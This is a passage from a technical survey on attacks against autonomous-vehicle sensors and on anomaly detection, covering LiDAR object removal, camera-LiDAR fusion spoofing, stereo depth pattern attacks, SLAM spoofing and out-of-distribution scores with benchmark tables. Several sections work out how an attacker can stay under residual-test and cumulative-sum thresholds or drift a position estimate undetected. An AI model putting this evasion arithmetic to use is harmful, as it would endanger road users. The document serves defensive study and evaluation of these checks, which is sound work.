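A test for phantom objects does not help when the attacker removes a real object, and it can make removal easier. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, erased points from a continuous sector of the LiDAR's view. To hide a car from the PointPillars detector, they had to erase a sector averaging 8.8 degrees without the phantom test CARLO and 8.0 degrees with it. CARLO treated the car's few remaining points as a phantom and deleted the detection.

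Real objects also cast shadows in LiDAR data, because no beam reaches the ground behind them. An earlier test looked for a shadow with no detected object in front of it, and then for stray points that might belong to a hidden object. It caught none of 80 removal attacks, because they left no stray points. Cao and colleagues changed the test to need only the shadow. Their software calculates the shadows that the detected objects should cast, subtracts them from the shadows in the point cloud, and raises an alarm if more than about 15 cubic metres remain. This version detected 91.2% of the attacks, but its FPR was 17.5%, which would mean nearly two false alarms every second at ten sweeps a second.

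Their second test is simpler and much more accurate. It sorts all the points by horizontal direction (azimuth) and raises an alarm if it finds a gap wider than one degree. Such gaps are rare in normal data because the lowest beams usually hit the road nearby, even when nothing else is in range. The test detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of 7,480 normal KITTI scenes, or about one false alarm every eight minutes at ten sweeps a second. It made no mistakes on 611 attacked and 75 normal recordings from a real sensor, and took about 8 milliseconds per scene.

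These results apply to only one way of removing objects. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the azimuth test does not detect attacks that add points or move them along the beam. Flooding, for example, leaves scattered points rather than a gap. They did not test an attacker who knew about either check.

### Objects that move unlike their label

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label fits its movement. It is designed for attacks that change the label, for example by making the car ahead appear to be a pedestrian so that the vehicle behind brakes. A tracker records the centre coordinates, height and width of the object's box in every frame. A small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from these numbers alone. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this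 prediction differs from the object detector's label. Five frames are enough for a reliable prediction.

On BDD100K, a dataset of real driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of normal objects, or an average of one false alarm in a scene with 20 tracked objects. It detected between 99.6% and 100% of adversarial patch attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker with white-box access also optimised the patch to change the shape and movement of the bounding box. PercepGuard still detected 98.7% of these attacks with the smallest patch, but 85.7% with the largest. When Man and colleagues let the attacker alter most of the scene below the sky, the detection rate fell to 42.4%.

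Using the vehicle's own speed as a check makes such attacks harder. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and an object ahead stays at a constant distance, it is almost certainly not a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its bounding box. Man and colleagues added the vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs and repeated the adaptive attack in the CARLA simulator.

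| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.7% |

Man and colleagues compare the 99.4% with the 85.7% on BDD100K, but part of that difference may come from the change of dataset. The third row is better evidence that speed helps detection, because the TPR fell by 14 percentage points within the same simulation once the attacker could falsify the speed.

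In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The network in these tests was trained only on simulated data. A network trained on data from the same simulator wrongly flagged 17% of normal objects in the BDD100K videos, so the high detection rate on the road may have come with a false alarm rate well above the 5% measured earlier.

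PercepGuard has little evidence of an attack if the label stays correct. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts a real vehicle's bounding box so that the prediction module outputs a different path for the vehicle. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The paper proposes checking the object's state against vehicle dynamics instead, since there are limits to how fast a real car can accelerate and turn.

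*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later check by largely the same team, uses more detail by examining an object's estimated components. The paper reported that adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested VOGUES against an attack on drones that follow a person. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker's box shrink, and the drone flies closer to restore the box to its old size. On average across four trackers, VOGUES raised an alarm in 88.8% of cases with the basic pattern, and in 52.4% when the attacker also optimised the pattern to look consistent over time.

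However, an ordinary umbrella caused an alarm in 66.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for normal tracking without one. The adaptive pattern therefore looked less suspicious than an ordinary umbrella. If an operator raised the threshold to stop the false alarms, the check would miss even more attacks. The attack lost little effectiveness by avoiding VOGUES. Its success rate fell from 78.7% to 69.4% against one tracker and rose against another.

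### Agreement between camera, LiDAR and radar

To compare two sensors, software must first express their measurements in the same coordinates. It can project a 3D box from the LiDAR into the camera image and measure how much it overlaps with the camera's box. Autoware, an open-source driving system, confirms an obstacle only if the overlap is at least 50%. Other systems combine the data earlier, inside a single neural network.

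Both designs make simple phantoms much less effective. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points where the camera showed no car, and the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion networks they tested. The fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were wrong even without an attack.

Requiring sensors to agree makes it easier to hide a real object, though. Suppose each sensor independently misses 5% of cars. A system that requires both sensors to detect a car misses almost 10% of them. A system that accepts either sensor's detection misses only 0.25%, but it also accepts every phantom. Cao and colleagues measured how three fusion systems responded when an attack removed all of an object's LiDAR points and left the camera undisturbed.

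| Fusion system | Cars detected, before and during attack | Pedestrians detected, before and during attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 72% → 6% | 73% → 4% |
| AVOD | 82% → 8% | 80% → 3% |
| Autoware | 44% → 0% | 63% → 0% |

The cars and pedestrians were still clearly visible in the camera images, but fusion discarded that evidence. Treating the disagreement between the camera and LiDAR as a warning would be safer. LIFE, a check for camera and LiDAR data, does this by matching the objects that the two sensors detect and by comparing their raw data. This approach causes more false alarms, according to *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, because the detectors often make mistakes on distant objects and each mistake can look like an attack.

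Radar can help because it measures speed as well as distance. A radio wave that bounces off a moving object changes frequency, and the change gives the object's speed along the line of sight. If the radar measures a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the distance in the LiDAR data should shrink by one metre every tenth of a second. A phantom made of laser pulses returns no radar echo. But many radars measure an object's sideways position only roughly, and pedestrians reflect radio waves weakly, so a missing echo doesn't prove an attack.

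### False points that agree with the camera

An attacker can also make false LiDAR data fit the camera image. A single camera shows the direction of a car but does not measure its distance directly. The car's box in the image therefore matches any position inside a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points inside the frustum of a real car, either in front of it or behind it. Because the false points lie in the same direction as the car the camera detects, the fusion software combines the two and reports a car at the wrong distance.

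In one example from Hallyburton and colleagues, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points, scattered at random about 7 metres behind it, made the fusion network report a car at the false position and none at the real one. The team simulated more than 75 million such attacks on three LiDAR-only and four fusion networks. Nearly every car 15–40 metres away was vulnerable on every network. This result assumes an attacker who always finds the best number of points and the best distance, because the team counted a car as vulnerable if any combination worked. None of the defences they examined, including CARLO and LIFE, could stop the attack.

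These tests did not include radar, which could in principle expose the false distance if it received an echo from the real car. A second camera some distance from the first could do the same by measuring depth independently.

### One cause that affects both sensors

Redundancy relies on two sensors not making the same mistake at the same time. In 2021, Yulong Cao and a different group of colleagues showed that a single physical object can fool both a camera and LiDAR. As Hallyburton and colleagues describe it, the attacker optimises the object's shape and texture using the gradients of the camera and LiDAR models together. The vehicle can then miss the object with both sensors and drive into it.

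As with an adversarial patch, the measurements are correct, and comparing the two detectors reveals no disagreement. The attack is harder to prepare than the frustum attack because the attacker needs white-box access to the models or a close copy of them. Checking the LiDAR points directly might still work, because a solid object returns echoes even if the neural network does not recognise it. The occupancy grid, for example, could mark that space as blocked.

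Stereo cameras have a shared weakness that requires no knowledge of any model. A stereo camera finds the same surface in a left and a right image and measures the sideways shift between them, called the disparity *d*. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{FB}{d}$$

where *F* is the focal length in pixels and *B* the distance between the two lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a disparity of 12 pixels means 10 metres. Now suppose the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. The stripes match equally well at disparities of 8, 12 and 16 pixels, which correspond to 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this ambiguity through the matching cost *C*, which is low where the two images look alike:

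$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

Here *x* is the pixel's position, *s* is the width of one repetition in pixels, and *n* is any whole number. The algorithm picks the disparity with the lowest cost, so tiny differences can decide which of several distances it reports.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. The paper traces the error to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and simulations suggest that it can work at up to 40 kilometres per hour. The study covered two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks,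 two commercial cameras and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR.

*DepthVanish* had earlier suggested that repetition alone would not be enough for an attack. A simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, and the attack succeeded only after further optimisation. This need not conflict with the result from Bhupathiraju and colleagues, because an ambiguous match can still be correct. They appear to have identified when the ambiguity produces a large error.

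Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that the problem can also occur naturally, for example with the stripes of a fence (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). A detector that looks for signs of deliberate manipulation would therefore be unsuitable.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work, and proposed one based on similarity scores, which measure how well the two images match at each possible disparity. A distinctive surface might score 0.97 at the correct disparity and no more than 0.60 elsewhere, while striped cloth might score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.96 at three disparities. Near-equal high scores are a sign that the distance is unreliable. The team changed the software for conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid selecting a wrong depth, and for neural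 networks they modified the models.

Retraining a network on misleading patterns is a weaker solution. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that retraining reduced the error rate on known patterns from over 70% to below 10%, but a new search still found other patterns that caused errors. The paper also suggests using LiDAR to correct the stereo estimate. LiDAR measures distance without matching two images, so stripes should not affect it, but it may place only a few points on a small or distant object.

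### Residuals in a tracking filter

All the checks so far look for a contradiction in kind, such as a missing shadow or the wrong label. A residual test measures how far a new reading is from its expected value, which the tracker's Kalman filter already supplies. The residual *r* is the measured position minus the predicted one, and *S* is the covariance matrix that describes how much *r* normally varies in each direction. The test calculates

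$$g = r^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} r$$

and rejects the measurement if *g* is too large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, *g* follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as *r* has dimensions. In two dimensions, the probability that *g* exceeds a threshold *t* is $e^{-t/2}$, so an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 9.21.

If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres on each axis and the axes are uncorrelated, *g* is the squared length of *r* divided by 0.25. Any measurement within $\sqrt{9.21 \times 0.25} \approx 1.5$ metres of the prediction therefore passes. An attacker who knows this can place every false measurement just inside that limit, on the same side of the prediction each time.

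The damage depends on the filter's gain, which is the share of the residual that the filter adds to its estimate. At a gain of 0.1, an offset of 1.5 metres moves the estimate by 15 centimetres. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the attacker can move the next measurement another 15 centimetres. At ten frames a second, the estimate drifts by about 1.5 metres every second. After two seconds, a car in the next lane could appear to be in the vehicle's own lane, although no measurement has failed the test.

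This calculation ignores noise. With the usual noise, an offset right at the limit will fail the check more than half the time, so the attacker has to choose a smaller one. An offset of 0.5 metres fails in about 4% of frames, compared with 1% in normal operation, and still moves the estimate by 0.5 metres a second.

A cumulative-sum test can detect this because it adds up small deviations over time:

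$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + g_t - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the sum *C* exceeds a limit *h*. The constant *b* should be slightly higher than the normal average of *g*, which is 2 in two dimensions. With *b* = 3, normal frames lower the sum by 1 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. An attacker who holds *g* at 9.21 raises the sum by about 6.2 per frame. With *h* = 20, the alarm comes in the fourth frame, after the estimate has moved by about half a metre.

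To avoid a steady rise, the attacker has to keep the average of *g* at or below 3. Without noise, that allows an offset of 0.87 metres and reduces the drift from 1.5 to 0.87 metres a second. Normal noise accounts for 2 of the 3, which limits the offset to 0.5 metres. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, this test produces a false alarm about every six minutes for each tracked object, compared with every ten seconds for the single-frame test. Raising *h* to 30 extends the interval between false alarms to almost two hours but delays detection of the strongest attack by one frame.

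The sum of *g* ignores direction, so it can miss a slow drift. Adding up the residuals themselves is more sensitive to drift. For example, an offset of 0.3 metres in each of 25 frames adds up to 7.5 metres, while independent noise alone would give a total with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. But real cars brake and turn. If the filter models cars as moving at constant speed, a braking car also produces a run of residuals in one direction, and engineers have to set the threshold high enough to allow for that.

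*FlyTrap* tests a related defence, VisionGuard, which predicts a drone's motion from its earlier motion and compares short-term and long-term residuals with thresholds. The umbrella attack went undetected at every setting tried, including settings at which normal flight raised an alarm. The test covered only one attacked and one normal flight in a simulator, each about 13 seconds long. But the result fits the calculation above, because the tracker's box shrinks smoothly, which makes the drone's approach look like ordinary flight.

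### Checking a vehicle's own position

Vehicles can make the same kind of error about their own position. Many estimate it by aligning each LiDAR sweep with earlier sweeps while building a map, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software pairs nearby points from different sweeps and ignores pairs that are farther apart than a set limit. This limit works much like the threshold in a residual test, and Nagata and colleagues exploited it in the same way. Their D-SLAMSpoof attack injects a false wall and moves it between sweeps by almost the full limit. When they halved the limit, the wall's most effective speed also halved.

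In simulations on recorded routes, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. In an indoor experiment with a real sensor, it succeeded nearly every time against all three SLAM programs. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which much smaller errors, 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane. At the drift of 1.5 metres a second in the tracking example, a car would exceed the ordinary-road limit after two frames and the motorway limit after five.

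Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with inertial sensors, yet they were still vulnerable. When a program merges both sources into a single estimate, false LiDAR data can corrupt the result. The defence, ISD-SLAM, therefore keeps the inertial estimate, which laser pulses cannot affect, separate. It combines the differences in direction and speed between the two estimates into one detector score:

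$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

The weights *w* determine how much each difference counts. When *D* crosses the threshold, the vehicle discards the SLAM position and navigates by its inertial sensors. After the attack, the software restarts SLAM from the position it estimated during the attack.

ISD-SLAM detected 97% of the attacks in simulation, with a precision of 96%. If the test data contained equal numbers of normal and attacked samples, the FPR was about 4%. Attacks are far rarer on real roads, so at that rate most alarms would be false. Switching to inertial navigation also makes the estimated position less accurate the longer the vehicle relies on it, because small measurement errors accumulate.

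Nagata and colleagues tuned the weights and the threshold in simulation, and they note that good values are hard to find when the route is unknown. They did not test ISD-SLAM against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could move the false wall more gradually, so that the position drifts too slowly for *D* to reach the threshold. More accurate inertial sensors would allow a lower threshold, so the attacker would have to keep the drift even slower to avoid detection.

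## Novelty scores computed from the perception network

A deer standing in the road can pass every check described so far. The camera works, the LiDAR receives real echoes from a solid body, and the two sensors agree on the deer's position. But a classifier trained only on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists has no label for a deer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a deer that such a network classifies as a car with high confidence.

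An OOD score turns the network's outputs or internal activations into a number that should separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Many scores are post-hoc, so engineers can add them to a trained network without retraining it. The maximum softmax score dates from 2017, the Mahalanobis score from 2018, energy from 2020 and nearest-neighbour distance from 2022. Researchers now use these four mainly as baselines for newer methods. In the next five formulas, a higher value means a more unusual input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

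### Scores from the output layer

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax score measures how far the largest probability falls short of certainty:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The energy score uses the same exponentials but does not divide by their sum:

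$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Suppose a network outputs the logits 10, 2 and 1 for car, cyclist and pedestrian. The exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to about 22,037. The top probability is therefore 22,026 / 22,037 = 0.9995, and the energy is −log 22,037 = −10.0.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | −2.46 |
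| 3, −5, −6 | 0.9995 | −3.0 |

The second input is more unusual than the first by both scores. The scores differ on the third input, whose logits are those of the first minus 7. Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by that amount. Energy therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, which helps only if unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller ones.

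### Scores from internal features

Just before the last layer, the network represents the input as a list of numbers *h*, the feature vector. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, it has 2,048 entries. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from *h* to the nearest class average:

$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class *c*, and $\Sigma_c$ is their covariance. The calculation is the same as the residual test in a tracking filter, with a class average in place of a predicted position. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class dataset, has only about 1,300 training images per class. Implementations therefore usually share one matrix between all classes.

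Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It compares *h* with the stored feature vectors of the training images and returns the distance to the *k*-th closest, $h_{(k)}$, after scaling all vectors to length 1:

$$N_k(x) = \left\| \frac{h}{\|h\|} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\|h_{(k)}\|} \right\|$$

Storing a 2,048-entry vector for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that nearest-neighbour search and a newer form of the Mahalanobis score both added considerable running time.

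Reconstruction error usually needs a second network. An encoder *E* compresses the image and a decoder *D* rebuilds it, and the score is the average squared difference over the *n* pixel values:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

Engineers train this network only on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar content badly. But the score depends on how hard the image is to rebuild, not on how the perception network handles it. The plain white side of a trailer is easy to rebuild, even if it was rare in training. Nitsch and colleagues also consider the extra computation a drawback for vehicles.

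### A confident answer far from the training data

A feature can be unusual without affecting the confidence. In a simplified network with four features, the first three are the logits for car, cyclist and pedestrian, and the last layer ignores the fourth. Cars in the training data average (10, 2, 1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first three features and 0.5 in the fourth. A deer produces (10, 2, 1, 4).

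The deer's logits are the same as an average car's, so the top probability is 0.9995 and the energy is −10.0. Its Mahalanobis distance from the car average is 4 / 0.5 = 8. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of real cars lie within a distance of 3.1. As long as the other class averages are farther away, the Mahalanobis score flags the deer, even though both output scores are normal.

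Real networks have many such directions. ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. It therefore matters which layer the distance is measured at. Nitsch and colleagues calculated their Mahalanobis distance from the logits, so it would miss the deer in this example.

The same sensitivity can cause false alarms. A car with an unusual paint job may also lie far from the average in a direction that the last layer ignores, even though the network classifies it correctly.

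### Scoring objects and pixels

These formulas give one score per image, but a driving scene contains many objects. An animal that covers 60 × 40 pixels fills less than 0.2% of a 1600 × 900 frame, so it may hardly affect the image's score.

Nitsch and colleagues scored each object separately. They cut cars, pedestrians and other road users out of the KITTI and nuScenes datasets and trained a classifier on the cut-outs. A second network generated artificial objects that were hard to assign to any class, and the classifier learned to give every class equal probability for these objects. This improved OOD detection compared with ordinary training. However, the test images meant to be unfamiliar came from ImageNet. Some of them show cars, and they differ from the roadside cut-outs in much more than their content.

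An object detector can do the same without cutting anything out, because each box it reports already has its own class scores and features. But it can't score the deer if it draws no box around it.

Semantic segmentation avoids this gap by assigning a class to every pixel. Each pixel has its own logits, so the softmax and energy formulas apply to it directly, and a 1600 × 900 frame gets 1.44 million scores. However, ordinary boundaries between classes can look anomalous. Where the road meets the pavement, the network may give road and pavement a probability of 0.5 each, which makes a harmless kerb look more anomalous than a deer that it confidently labels as a car.

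Newer methods use masks as well as individual pixels. A mask is a region that the network proposes as a single object or surface. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) combines a mask-based network with a vision-language model, which represents images and text as comparable vectors. Adding a mask-level comparison to the pixel-level one changed each of the three reported measures by at most 0.7 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from the pixel-level comparison.

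### Near and far test sets

Researchers test OOD scores by mixing a network's normal test images with images from another dataset. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes near-OOD sets, which contain new classes but pictures that look like the normal ones, from far-OOD sets, which also differ in style or type of scene. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, a near set might show other animals and a far set might show handwritten digits.

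The usual measure besides AUROC is "FPR at 95% TPR", or FPR95. In these image tests, "positive" means normal, the reverse of the convention used here. FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD images that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of normal images and wrongly flags the other 5%. It appears as "miss rate" in the tables below. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the four post-hoc scores with their own method, PRO. It moves the input a few small steps in the direction that lowers the network's confidence and keeps the lowest confidence it finds. Confidence tends to fall further for unfamiliar inputs. These are averages over two near and four far test sets for CIFAR-10:

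| Score | Near: miss rate | Near: AUROC | Far: miss rate | Far: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 48.2% | 0.880 | 31.7% | 0.907 |
| Energy | 61.3% | 0.876 | 41.7% | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.9% | 0.842 | 32.2% | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.0% | 0.906 | 24.3% | 0.930 |
| PRO | 33.9% | 0.907 | 27.5% | 0.923 |
| PRO on a more robust network | 25.8% | 0.932 | 16.9% | 0.959 |

Energy has nearly the same AUROC as maximum softmax but misses many more images at this threshold, so AUROC alone can hide a difference that matters in use. Small gaps in miss rate mean little, because *AOE* (2026) reports the same near-OOD miss rate for maximum softmax with a spread of ±3.9 percentage points. The last row shows the clearest improvement, which came from changing the network as well as the score.

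PRO's advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On the standard network, PRO missed 54.7% of near and 56.1% of far images, compared with 54.8% and 58.7% for maximum softmax. Both scores missed more of the far images, so the near and far categories are only a rough guide to difficulty.

Stoica and colleagues also use the instability of unfamiliar inputs, but they measure it with 25 randomly disturbed copies of each image. They designed their method to withstand attacks, which seems to reduce its accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.847, while Chen and colleagues measured 0.903 for the same underlying score without the random copies.

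Park and colleagues use the curvature of the network's loss, which is how sharply its slope changes. On CIFAR-10, their measure of the sharpest curvature was 6 times higher for near-OOD images than for normal ones, and 17 times higher for far-OOD images. Measuring this directly takes too long, so their FOLD score estimates it from the features and logits, which takes little more time than running the network. Averaged over four datasets, the best version of FOLD had an AUROC of 0.879 and a miss rate of 40.1%. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.862 and 43.2%, so FOLD's advantage over it is mainly speed.

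How well a score works can also depend heavily on the dataset. In their results, the original Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.879 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.667 on ImageNet, where maximum softmax had 0.816.

### The hardest images

Using a stronger network improves detection more than most changes of score do, but not for every kind of unfamiliar image. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 post-hoc scores on EVA02-L, an ImageNet classifier with 305 million parameters, and reported the best score for each test set.

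| Test set | OOD images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic because an engineer has to choose one score without knowing which unfamiliar objects will appear. In this table, the best score was sometimes a version of Mahalanobis and sometimes one of two other scores.

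Fi-ImageNet-1k, the team's own test set, consists of mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. One shows a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish, with the label "electric ray". Annotators kept only images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. The set is hard because people had already mistaken these objects for known classes. Using ImageNet's own images also avoids a problem with images from another source, which may differ in style, so that a detector can respond to the style without recognising that the object is new. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, all eight classifiers missed at least 64% of the images, whichever of the 21 scores was used.

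Vision-language models offer another approach, which compares an image with the names of classes. A method called NegLabel adds the names of things outside the known classes and calculates

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

where *a* measures the similarity between image and name, $t_c$ are the known names and $\hat t_m$ the added ones. A low value means that the added names fit better, so the detector flags the image. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. With SigLIP2, one of the strongest vision-language models they tested, this reduced the miss rate from 71.8% to 51.3%.

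When the model was given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, the miss rate fell to 6.0%. The model could tell these objects apart from the known classes, but only when it had their names. That is a serious limitation for a vehicle, because nobody can list everything that might end up on a road.

The gap between easy and difficult images is just as wide for other detectors of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 37.3% of the images in CIFAR-100 but none of the handwritten digits in MNIST. A good average can therefore come largely from images that no vehicle will encounter.

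### Results on road scenes

Road-scene benchmarks measure detection pixel by pixel, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. FPR95 is therefore the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones. Researchers also report average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports one of the best recent results, with an FPR95 of 2.9% and an AP of 92.8% on SMIYC-Anomaly, whose objects are varied and conspicuous. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks OoDDINO first on RoadAnomaly, with an FPR95 of 2.1% and an AP of 95.2%. However, RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, all selected to show unusual objects, so it is a poor measure of false alarms during ordinary driving.

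Small objects are harder to detect. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the best AP in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* was 75.0%. Even a low FPR may not be enough when the object is small. If a detector finds 95% of an object that covers 2,400 pixels in a 1600 × 900 frame, it flags 2,280 pixels correctly. With an FPR of 2.9%, it also flags about 41,700 normal pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in 19 belongs to the object.

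AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how rare the anomalous pixels are. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on Fishyscapes Static. Maximum softmax has an AUROC of 0.931 but an AP of only 26.8%, while DenseHybrid (2022) has an AUROC of 0.991 and an AP of 76.2%. An operator would see far more false alarms with maximum softmax, even though the AUROCs differ by only 0.06.

The choice of objects also limits what these tests measure. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), Fishyscapes leaves out images in which the anomaly is a bicycle or a child. That makes sense in a test of novelty, since the Cityscapes training data has classes for people and bicycles. But it means that a novelty benchmark does not count it as an error when a network overlooks a child on the road, which is a very dangerous mistake.

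### Novelty and error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the general case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors, and that novelty is only a substitute for this. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs for which it gives the right answer Ω(*x*):

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor would flag every input that the model gets wrong and no others. A perfect OOD detector would also flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, so the system would stop or slow down unnecessarily. It would also accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which is dangerous.

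Brightened images show both effects. The team's CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened copies. At those rates, it would make 63 errors on 1,000 originals and 196 on their brightened copies. A detector that flagged every brightened copy and no originals would be perfect at OOD detection, but it would catch only 76% of the classifier's errors and reject 804 correct answers.

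Guérin and colleagues tested this idea on 27 OOD datasets with each of two network architectures. A third of the datasets contained new classes, a third contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial examples. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. It missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of the tests with new classes, and a larger share in the other two groups.

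Those tests contained a large share of novel images, and the problem grows when novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel and the model is right on 93.7% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on novel ones and about 624 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would then catch only 14% of the errors.

The team also compared six real monitors, including maximum softmax, energy and Mahalanobis. The monitors ranked differently for OOD detection than for error detection, so an OOD benchmark can lead an engineer to choose the wrong monitor. The team tested only on small images with one object each and used the test labels to help choose each threshold. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different on a road, but the logical distinction between OOD detection and error detection does not depend on the dataset.

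Some newer tests partly reflect this view. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" evaluation, in which corrupted or stylised images of known classes count as normal. A detector then gets no credit for flagging a snowy picture of a car, even if the model mistakes the car for a truck.

There are still good reasons to look for novelty. Guérin and colleagues accept that a model is always wrong about a class it has no label for, so every correct novelty alarm about such a class is also a correct error alarm. Ferreira and colleagues, in their later survey, keep novelty as a separate category even though they prefer to judge monitors by errors. A monitor may catch one kind of error well and another badly, so engineers have to test each kind. Novel inputs also need a different response from other errors, because a system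 that meets an unknown object should not count on the same model for a better answer.

Error detection also needs correct answers to compare against. Guérin and colleagues consider these easy to get because labelled test sets exist, but the labels can leave out novel objects. If a dataset has no label for deer and the object detector misses one, an evaluation against those labels records no error. A test set with marked anomalies would expose the failure, and on the road a pixel-level novelty score might still flag the deer.

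## From detector score to alarm and response

A high novelty score for the deer affects the vehicle only if software compares the score with a threshold and the vehicle has an action to take in response. Engineers usually choose the threshold from normal data alone, because normal driving data is plentiful and they don't know what the next anomaly will look like.

### Setting the threshold

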